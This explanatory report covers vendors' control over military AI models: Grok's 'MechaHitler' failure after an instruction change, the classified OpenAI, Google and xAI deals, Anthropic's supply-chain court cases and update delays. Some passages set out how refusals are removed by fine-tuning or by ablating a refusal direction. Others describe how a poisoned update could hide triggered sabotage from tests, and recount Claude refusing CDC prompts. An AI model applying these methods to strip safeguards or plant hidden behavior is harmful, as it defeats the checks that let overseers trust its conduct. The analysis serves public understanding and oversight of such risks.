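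The July failure began at about 11 p.m. on July 7, when an ordinary software update by xAI changed code that fed into the bot and restored a set of old instructions. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff noticed the problem on the morning of July 8 and found the responsible lines by removing parts of the prompt and testing the results. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

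xAI says the weights played no part in either failure, but this is hard for outsiders to check. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* questions this account, pointing out that the new Grok 4 model was searching for Musk's own posts when users asked about contested political topics. xAI said it would correct this in the model itself. The prompt may have triggered the July answers, and training may have made them more likely.

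xAI's published prompt history, which the company was updating by hand, did not show the July change. The programmer Simon Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the "tell it like it is" line was missing. A customer who checked the history every day would have missed the instruction that xAI later blamed.

The Pentagon signed its prototype agreement with xAI in the same month. A government version of Grok would presumably have its own system prompt, so military users might have avoided both changes. But a vendor-run military service also applies one set of instructions to every user at once. xAI's edit would not have affected a government-run copy of a model, though a careless government administrator could still make a similar edit.

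### OpenAI's classified agreement

OpenAI has described more ongoing control over its classified deployment than Google or Anthropic has reported over theirs. Its February 2026 agreement keeps the models in the cloud and leaves OpenAI in control of the safety stack. OpenAI says it has not supplied "guardrails off" models or models without safety training.

OpenAI set three red lines for uses it says it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It says it can verify for itself that nobody crosses them, partly by running and updating classifiers. Its cleared engineers help the government use the system, and its safety researchers help improve it over time. A February 27 contract amendment obtained by The Intercept allows OpenAI's engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that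 direct US military operations.

A company that hands over static weights has to do all this work in advance. Suppose that after three months some users find a wording that gets the model to compile files on American citizens. OpenAI could train a classifier to recognize the wording and switch it on for every user of the service, perhaps on the same day. It could also rewrite the system prompt. It is unclear from the published terms whether OpenAI could replace the weights without the Pentagon's approval. The supplier of a static copy would not learn about the wording unless the customer reported it, and could then only offer the customer a new model to install.

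This access is a risk for the military, since OpenAI could make a mistake like xAI's and spread it just as fast. A classifier also cannot enforce every red line. For example, a request to sort a list of names and addresses may look the same whether the people on it are foreign soldiers or American protesters.

It is also unclear what OpenAI may do about a request that is lawful but crosses a red line. The contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. On March 2, after public criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

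The Intercept still reads the contract as allowing any use that the government considers legal. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, so a later change in the law would not loosen its limits. That answer doesn't cover a use that is already lawful. To block such a use, OpenAI would have to rely on its discretion over the safety stack, and the Pentagon might object that a filter was blocking something the contract allows. The February 27 amendment has a "System Oversight" section that may deal with such disputes, but the government redacted the whole section before release.

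The Pentagon wanted a model that refused less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that asks for "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security work, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon now agrees, but its lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version and retracted this only after The Intercept contacted OpenAI.

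Both denials are specific, so the current contract probably doesn't contain the phrase. The February 27 amendment still has a section on testing and refining Mission Models, which is again blacked out. OpenAI may have agreed in that section to train a model that refuses fewer military requests. This would be consistent with its promise not to supply models without safety training, because a developer can train a model to accept some kinds of request and still refuse others.

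### Google's and xAI's terms

Google reached its own agreement for classified work in late April 2026 and reportedly gave the government more say over the filters. Under the terms, first reported by The Information and quoted by 9to5Google, Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with the "full discretion" that OpenAI says it kept.

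The word "assist" suggests that Google's staff would make the changes, or at least help to make them. If so, the government could direct changes but would need Google's help to make them. The military would know about any change it had asked for, but not necessarily about changes Google made on its own initiative, which the reported wording does not prevent.

In Google's contract, both sides also agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control, according to PYMNTS. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, but the reported wording supports his criticism. "Should not" is weaker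 than "will not", the phrase in OpenAI's contract, and Google cannot count on its filters to enforce its preferences because it must help loosen them on request.

Less is public about xAI. In February, it accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard for Grok on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The reports do not specify whether xAI kept the power to adjust Grok's filters, shared it as Google did, or gave it to the Pentagon.

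None of the three classified agreements is public in full. OpenAI has published selected clauses, and The Intercept has a heavily redacted amendment. The full details of Google's contract are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages on the four companies' deals, but as of September 8, 2026, it was still waiting for the classified deployment documents for every company except OpenAI. It found no "System Oversight" section in the Google and xAI papers it had. This is weak evidence that those companies lack oversight rights, because OpenAI's section appears only in its agreement for classified networks, and the government had not yet released the equivalent papers for the other two.

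### The refusals at the CDC

A vendor that gives up every filter still influences a model through its training. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objected to a company's policy preferences being "baked into the model" when he defended the action against Anthropic, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*.

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The reports do not include the prompts, but a disease agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and AI companies make their public models cautious on that subject. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence.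 Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

The court did not say whether training or filters caused the refusals, and the commercial Claude has both. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, and separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. If the CDC had run the commercial weights on its own server without Anthropic's safeguards, that would have ended any refusals caused by the filters but not any caused by training.

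A customer who wants different trained behavior needs different weights. Anthropic supplies such weights to national security users as Claude Gov. Claude Gov's only real-time safeguard records risk scores and cannot intervene. The CDC's problem arose because the agency had the public version of the model, and solving it required the vendor's help.

### What a government can change when it holds the weights

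A government that holds open weights can fine-tune them itself, on data that the model's maker may not see. An intelligence agency could use classified reports, for instance, so that the model learned the agency's code names and its style of assessment. Engineers collect example prompts with the answers they want, and then adjust the weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ log P(answer | prompt; θ)

where the sum runs over all the examples. L is large when the model gives the wanted answers a low probability, so reducing it makes those answers more likely.

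The engineers do not have to retrain every weight. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, they leave each large table of weights W unchanged and train two much thinner tables, A and B. The server then uses W + BA in place of W. A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If A and B are 16 numbers wide, the engineers train about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. A fairly small team can therefore fine-tune a model, though the Army's CamoGPT team had not trained one of its own by August 2025.

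A model fine-tuned on secret documents can memorize passages from them, so the government has to give the new file the same protection as the documents. The agency also has to repeat the fine-tuning when it moves to a newer base model, because the thin tables work properly only with the weights they were trained beside.

The same technique can remove trained refusals. Engineers fine-tune the model on requests that it used to decline, paired with full answers, until it stops declining them. Another method needs no new training examples of that kind. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, h. Engineers compare these lists for requests the model refuses and requests it answers, and look for a direction r that separates the two groups. They then edit the weights so that the model in effect computes

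h′ = h − (h · r)r

where r has length 1. This subtracts the part of h that points toward refusal. The method does not work equally well on every model, and either method can damage other behavior or remove refusals that the government wanted to keep. The new version therefore needs fresh testing.

Removing a refusal does not make a model competent at the task it had refused. Anthropic limited Claude's use in autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that Claude could not yet do such work reliably. If that is right, a version of Claude that never refused would still do the work unreliably.

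Licenses set legal limits on some of these changes. Some open-weight licenses allow almost any use or modification, while others forbid specific uses. A license cannot physically stop a government from fine-tuning a model on a classified network, and the maker would probably not find out, but the government's own lawyers and contractors may still insist on compliance. It is harder to tell whether a government can change closed weights on its own machines, such as those of OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos. The laboratory may be technically able to alter the weights, but the contract could forbid it, and the two sides have not published its terms.

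Without the maker's cooperation, a government lacks the original training data and a full account of what the training rewarded. It can correct a behavior it notices but may not know what else to look for. It also depends on the maker for the next major version, unless it can afford to train one itself.

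## Can a vendor switch off or sabotage a model that a military relies on?

A vendor that runs the servers can switch a model off at any time, although its contract or the law may forbid it. If the vendor has instead delivered a copy to someone else's machine and cannot reach that machine, it cannot switch the model off. It could still train hidden behavior into the copy before delivery, or into the next version.

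Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon have produced the fullest public record of how much control a vendor keeps over a model the military uses. Pentagon officials had to explain how they thought Anthropic could interfere with Claude, and Anthropic's staff had to describe their access in court declarations. Two federal courts then reached opposite results within a month of each other.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

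In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow every lawful use. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance that AI makes possible. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei refused on February 26, according to the U.S. District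 Court for the Northern District of California, and the designation followed.

Anthropic's terms for military users had always contained those two limits. They allowed many other uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. While the limits were in force, a Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work, and the Pentagon's AI office signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026, so its security concern was new, and the courts had to decide how seriously to take it.

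### Emil Michael's claims

Under Secretary Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and also wrote the case against the company. His four-page memorandum of March 2, 2026, was the only analysis behind the designation.

Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation if it felt the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also claimed that the model could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box, controlled by a hostile company, that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

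"Backdoor" can mean two things, and the litigation used the word in both senses. One is a concealed way into a computer, through which Anthropic could reach a running model if the machine had a connection. The other is hidden behavior that someone has trained into the weights and that appears only under a chosen condition, such as a certain phrase in the prompt. An air gap does not stop this second kind, because the behavior is already in the weights file.

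Michael also gave reasons for thinking that Anthropic might interfere. He wrote that the company had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Even if Michael remembered the meeting correctly, the call would have been a contractual duty, so skipping it would have breached the agreement but would not have stopped Claude from working.

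His other main example was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a remark to a Pentagon software contractor. Press reports that Anthropic put into the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael named no step that Anthropic took to stop it. The episode is evidence that somebody at Anthropic was uneasy, but it does little to show that the company would disable a model during a battle.

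### What Anthropic could reach

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov on platforms that Anthropic's partners run. Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it gives the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, according to the company's declarations, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model.

If that is true, Michael's first two claims fail. The problem with his drift claim is that Claude Gov's weights are static, so the model cannot degrade or change on its own. Anthropic cannot feed new data into a deployed copy or patch it like ordinary software. To change the model, it has to train a new one that completely replaces the old one. A static model can still become less useful as the world changes, because it learns nothing new, but this happens without any interference from the vendor.

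Anthropic would also have had trouble finding out that anybody had broken either of its two limits on military use. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring software gives them. The limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. In Michael's scenario, Anthropic would have had to notice a forbidden use and then act on it during the operation. On this evidence, it could do neither unless somebody, such as a contractor, told it about the use and also reached the model on its behalf.

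The fourth claim, about hidden biases and backdoors, is the hardest to dismiss, because a static model can carry hidden behavior as easily as any other. The response in the record is that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations before the department puts a new Claude model into operation. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise these evaluations and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

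Most of these facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in the outcome. His account is still fairly strong evidence, because the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and could have shown the court a remote connection if one existed. Government lawyers offered nothing to contradict him, and they stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model.

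The findings are also limited to Anthropic's access to Claude Gov. Neither lawsuit tested what Palantir or a cloud company could do, and whoever runs the servers can shut them down. The findings don't apply to the ordinary commercial Claude either, whose safeguards can intervene.

### From a kill switch to a poisoned update

The government changed its argument within weeks. On March 17, 2026, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. He left this claim out of his next declaration, on March 24, and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summary judgment stage, when each side asks the judge to decide the case on the written record, government lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern" and described the threat as model poisoning instead.

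To poison an update, Anthropic would train a new version of Claude to behave normally in almost every situation but to refuse, or give subtly wrong answers, under a condition it had chosen in advance. The Pentagon and the cloud providers would test the version, see nothing wrong and approve it. Technicians would then install it, and the hidden behavior would stay inactive in the weights until a prompt met the condition. Anthropic would not need to connect to the machine or see the prompts. The government's lawyers added that Anthropic could do this secretly to enforce its own moral and policy judgments, whatever contract it had signed.

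This argument is much better than the first because it doesn't depend on access that Anthropic lacks. It also applies to every company that trains a closed model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model, which left "trust" as the only reason for singling out Anthropic.

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case on August 27, 2026, did not think that reason was enough. She found that the government had offered no evidence that existing tests would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic. The Pentagon had also been auditing its Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not claim to have found wrongdoing. The Pentagon decides when to install a new Claude model, so a threat from a future version gave it no reason to skip the usual notice and hearing. Lin observed that many other defense suppliers could also try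 to slip unwanted functions into an update.

Her point about testing is stronger legally than technically. The government lost on that point because it had to support its claim and did not try. But its failure to offer support does not show that the tests would work, and whether any test can reliably detect a poisoned model is still an open research question.

Lin's argument about the government's own behavior was stronger. In February, Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes sense only if the military needed the model. The Pentagon then planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after calling the company a threat. On March 4, two days after his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for cybersecurity. The Pentagon may have planned for six months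 because removing Claude immediately would have harmed military operations, but that does not explain the email.

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. She also set aside the supply chain designation made under one federal law, section 3252. She found that Anthropic did not meet that law's definition of a risk and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had not told Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the department's rules require it to come from the under secretary for intelligence.

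*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that sided with the Pentagon, argued that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Even without a kill switch, an officer might hesitate to plan around a model whose next version could refuse more requests, or whose maker could sue the department. But the control that Anthropic had reserved was a promise in a contract, and the Pentagon could have dealt with it by not renewing the contract, which Lin's order left it free to do.

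### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

Hegseth had made a second designation on March 3, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under that law, so Anthropic had to bring a separate case there (No. 26-1049).

In April, the three judges refused to suspend the designation while the case went on and asked both sides to address whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At the hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the kill switch, because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, stressed trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines",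 Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

On September 25, 2026, the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

The majority began with the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. One part of the definition covers a product if "any person" might "manipulate" how it is built or how it works, and so "deny" users a function it is supposed to provide. Katsas and Rao had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they held that the definition requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

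On this reading, Anthropic can be a risk without sabotaging anything, because it trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and a user who needs one of those tasks done loses a function of the product. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. An openly trained refusal would therefore count as a risk in much the same way as a hidden one.

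Anthropic answered that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. The majority did not find otherwise, but replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". A military that keeps a fixed copy is safe from its vendor's later decisions, but the copy falls further behind with every new release. The military will eventually want a newer version, and the vendor will have decided how that version behaves.

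This is the government's strongest point, and it is compatible with Lin's findings. The Pentagon controls installation, so over a few months it can protect itself well by refusing a new version and keeping the old one. Over several years, refusing every new version means giving up most of the benefit of having a leading vendor. The military could then switch to another company, but that company would also train its models as it saw fit. Anyone who rents a closed model therefore depends on its maker, but this doesn't show that depending on Anthropic is worse than depending on OpenAI or Google.

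The majority filled that gap with the Pentagon's reasons for distrusting Anthropic. Michael had written that the executive's question about the overseas operation raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Katsas and Rao accepted that the Pentagon could act on the combination of those doubts, the company's refusal of the contract term, and its power to alter guardrails and weights in later versions. They held that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion, and that balancing the risks was a job for the president and the secretary of war. They also allowed Hegseth to make a clean break without examining every contractor's use of Claude to see whether a narrower measure would be enough.

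The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It found that even if the Pentagon had wrongly skipped advance notice, the mistake did no harm, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on March 19, answered them and lost again on June 3. The judges agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but they found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

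### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the same definition differently. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the terms listed with it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to apply to a contractor that honestly and openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

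Henderson also argued that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. This seems right. Every major vendor trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI has said that it will not give the Pentagon models without safety training. If a trained refusal counts as manipulation, the law covers all of these companies, and the secretary has wide discretion over which to exclude.

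The majority could answer that judges are badly placed to decide which suppliers a military should trust in wartime. The court reasoned similarly in April when it refused to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary and docket, the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department gets AI during an active conflict.

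The disagreement is over whether it matters that a vendor discloses its restrictions. A customer can test for a restriction, plan around it or buy something else only if it knows the restriction exists. That is a good reason to treat disclosed and secret restrictions as different security risks, as Henderson's reading does. But a refusal delays an officer in the middle of a task just as long whether or not the vendor disclosed the restriction in a contract.

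### Why the two courts disagreed

Most of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252, which Lin applied, defines the risk as the possibility that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier's public position on contract terms. The 2018 law uses "any person" instead of "adversary" and adds the broader word "manipulate". Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition.

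| Question | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which law? | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Does the vendor need a bad motive? | Yes | No; Judge Henderson would have required one |
| Can Anthropic reach a deployed model? | No, and the government does not dispute it | The majority did not rely on such access |
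| What about later versions? | The Pentagon tests them and decides when to install them | Anthropic shapes each one, and the Pentagon cannot do without them |
| Did the Pentagon have to try milder measures? | Yes, and it did not show that it had considered any | It could make a clean break |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
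| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The different laws don't fully explain why the two courts disagreed, because the courts also reached different conclusions about the government's motive, which is a question of fact. They were partly judging different acts. Lin also reviewed the president's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's post forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, a ban for which the government conceded it had no legal basis. The order and the post both attacked the company's ideology in strong language, which made retaliation easier to see. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law. But both designations relied on the same memorandum by Michael. Lin took its complaints about Anthropic's statements to the press as direct evidence of retaliation, while Katsas and Rao saw a contract dispute.

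Neither court found that Anthropic could switch off or alter a model that the Pentagon was already running. The two rulings differed much less on this technical question than in their results.

### Where the cases stand

The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law remains in force, although Lin set aside the other designation. On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

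Legal commentators think the request for a rehearing has a fair chance of success. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision by then.

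In the California case, Lin's preliminary order of March 26 blocked the government's measures while the case went on. The government appealed in April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. WIRED expects years of further appeals over both rulings, according to Bot Mutiny. Until those courts decide, an AI company that openly limits military use cannot be sure whether American law treats it as a difficult supplier or as a security threat.

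### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

A provider that runs the service can switch it off, which Anthropic could not do. In August 2025, *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on September 25, 2025, its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

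Microsoft did this without reading the unit's data. Smith said the company had respected the customer's privacy and relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the reporting. Those records included evidence that the ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. A host can therefore enforce its terms even when it has promised not to read a customer's data, because its billing and usage records may provide enough evidence.

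Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company was able to enforce that rule by disabling the customer's services. Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude Gov, but it would have needed a court or the Pentagon's cooperation to enforce it.

The case is only partly comparable to cutting off a military language model. Microsoft disabled a mix of storage and AI services rather than one model that troops were using in combat. It acted against one unit and kept other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work. The cutoff was also slow. Smith announced it about seven weeks after the first report, and *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Dutch data center within days of the story's publication. A customer with that much warning can save its files, but it still has to find another provider for the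 AI services.

Any vendor-run service carries the same risk, probably including the products on GenAI.mil. An American vendor would have strong reasons not to cut off the Pentagon, since it could lose its contracts, be sued or face action under the Defense Production Act. Those reasons would influence the company's leaders but would not stop an outage, a bankruptcy or a rogue employee.

### How long it took to replace Claude

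In 2026, the US government itself switched Claude off, and some civilian agencies did so almost at once. On February 27, the day of the president's order, the General Services Administration announced it was suspending all Anthropic models on USAi, a service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Within a week, Treasury staff could no longer use Anthropic's models, and officials at the Department of Homeland Security had told their staff to set up firewall blocks.

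An agency can block a chatbot in minutes, but rebuilding work that depends on it can take much longer, so the speed of these shutdowns is little evidence of how well the agencies coped afterward. Trade groups for government contractors told Lin's court that their members faced broken workflows and might have to re-engineer products with Claude built into them. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

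The Pentagon needed far more time. On March 5, its chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by the start of September. Vincent reported that the work was about 90 percent done on September 10 and that officials expected to move the remaining classified work by October. The department missed the deadline slightly, despite orders from the top and several competitors eager to take over.

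Half a year is probably a reasonable estimate of how long a large military needs to change its main classified model under pressure. It could be too long, because Lin's preliminary order in March suspended one of the two designations and may have reduced the urgency, although the Pentagon remained free to change suppliers. It could also be too short, because Claude kept working throughout the transition and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with it. A military whose hosted model disappeared overnight would have to do the same work without a working model in the meantime, unless it already had a second vendor in place.

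Changing suppliers may also have increased the kind of control that Michael first warned about. Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov while it was running. ChatGPT took over part of Claude's work in Maven, and OpenAI's February agreement lets the company update its classifiers while the military is using the model. If that agreement covers Maven, the Pentagon now relies for that work on a vendor that could interfere during an operation.

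## How fast does a vendor's update reach military users?

A vendor's update can reach military users within minutes or take more than half a year, depending on what the vendor changes and where the model runs. A company that controls its own filters can tighten them on the day it spots a problem. GenAI.mil users waited about eight weeks for a new Gemini model and nearly seven months for ChatGPT after OpenAI announced it. These delays protect users from some bad updates but also hold back urgent fixes.

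### Prompts, versions and new models

The smallest update changes a system prompt or filter. On a commercial service, an employee edits the prompt or switches on a new classifier, a colleague may review the change, and the servers apply it to the next request.

A vendor can also put a new version behind an existing model name. It trains or fine-tunes the new version, runs its own tests, perhaps tries it on a small share of users, and then points the name at the new weights.

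A new model or product usually needs approval before military users can use it. On an IL5 service, the vendor has to load the model onto accredited servers, and the Pentagon has to accept it. On an air-gapped network, somebody also has to carry the file in, scan it, test the model and install it.

An air gap slows some of these changes more than others. A system prompt is a page or two of text, which an administrator on site can retype in minutes. A new classifier is a separate weights file and has to be brought across the gap like any other software. The vendor cannot remotely point a model name at a new version on an air-gapped machine, so only somebody inside can change the version without users knowing.

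| Change | Commercial service | IL5 service | Air-gapped network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New prompt or filter | Minutes to hours | Possibly as fast; the approval rules are not public | Minutes for text typed on site; longer for a new classifier |
| New version behind the same name | About a day, once the vendor decides | No published measurement | Only when somebody on site installs it |
| New model in an existing service | Release day | About eight weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro | No published measurement |
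| New product or service | Release day | 203 days from announcement to launch for ChatGPT | About 14 months after public release for Microsoft's GPT-4 service |

### Can prompts and filters on GenAI.mil change without new approval?

A vendor can probably make small changes without a new security review, although the Pentagon does not appear to have published a rule. Federal security reviews focus on significant changes. The government's guide to managing security risk, written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines these as changes likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy posture. Moving data to a new data center clearly qualifies. Rewriting a paragraph in a system prompt does not alter the network connections, encryption or user accounts, so a vendor could reasonably treat it as routine maintenance.

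That reasoning works less well for a language model than for ordinary software. A new line in the prompt could make a model follow instructions it finds inside a document, which is a security problem even though no server has changed. A reviewer could therefore classify the same edit as routine or significant, depending on whether the review covers the servers or the model's behavior.

Company statements about GenAI.mil suggest frequent changes. Google said its design supports continuous updates so that the department can integrate new models as they appear (Alleyne, 2025, *Pentagon Deploys Google's Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*). OpenAI built safeguards into both the model and the surrounding platform, and the Pentagon expects to add features to ChatGPT Mil over time. It is unclear from these accounts who must approve a new prompt. A contract could require notice of every edit or leave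 all edits to the vendor.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro

The best measurement of an update's delay on GenAI.mil comes from Google, which supplied the update. Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) quotes Karen Dahut, the chief executive of Google Public Sector, as saying in April 2026 that the portal's users were getting Gemini 3.1 Pro "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers", who had gained access in February.

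The dates support this figure. The Pentagon announced the model on April 27, according to *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026). Even if commercial customers did not receive the model until the last day of February, the announcement came 58 days later. But military users had already been using a preview for several weeks, so some may have waited only about a month.

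The same announcement included Gemini 3.0 Flash, a faster and cheaper model that Google had released to the public in December 2025. It took more than four months to reach military users. Google and the Pentagon may have given it a lower priority, but the longer wait suggests that eight weeks is not the normal delay for every model.

Dahut credited the speed to the way Google built its government service. Some cloud companies keep separate data centers for government customers, so they maintain and accredit a second version of their product. Google instead uses software to isolate part of its commercial cloud, so it can submit its commercial product for approval. Dahut was promoting that product at a Google conference and did not compare its update with a competitor's. His explanation is still plausible, because a company that maintains one version has less to rebuild each time.

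Sources differ slightly on what system GenAI.mil runs on. Alleyne reports that it runs on Google Distributed Cloud, which NATO bought in its air-gapped form, while Google Cloud (2025) says Gemini for Government uses the company's IL5-authorized commercial cloud. Dahut's explanation fits Google Cloud's description better.

### The 30-day target

Eight weeks is quick for military software but nearly twice as long as the Pentagon's target. In the AI strategy that Secretary Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the latest models can be "deployed within 30 days of public release". The strategy makes meeting this deadline a primary criterion for future model purchases, so a vendor that misses it could lose business.

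The target is loosely worded. Hegseth did not define "deployed", and a preview for a few thousand people might count. In the memorandum, he called for rapid updates "across all echelons" but did not specify whether the 30 days apply equally to an unclassified website and a Top Secret network. The memorandum also covers future purchases, but Google, OpenAI and xAI had already signed their prototype agreements in 2025.

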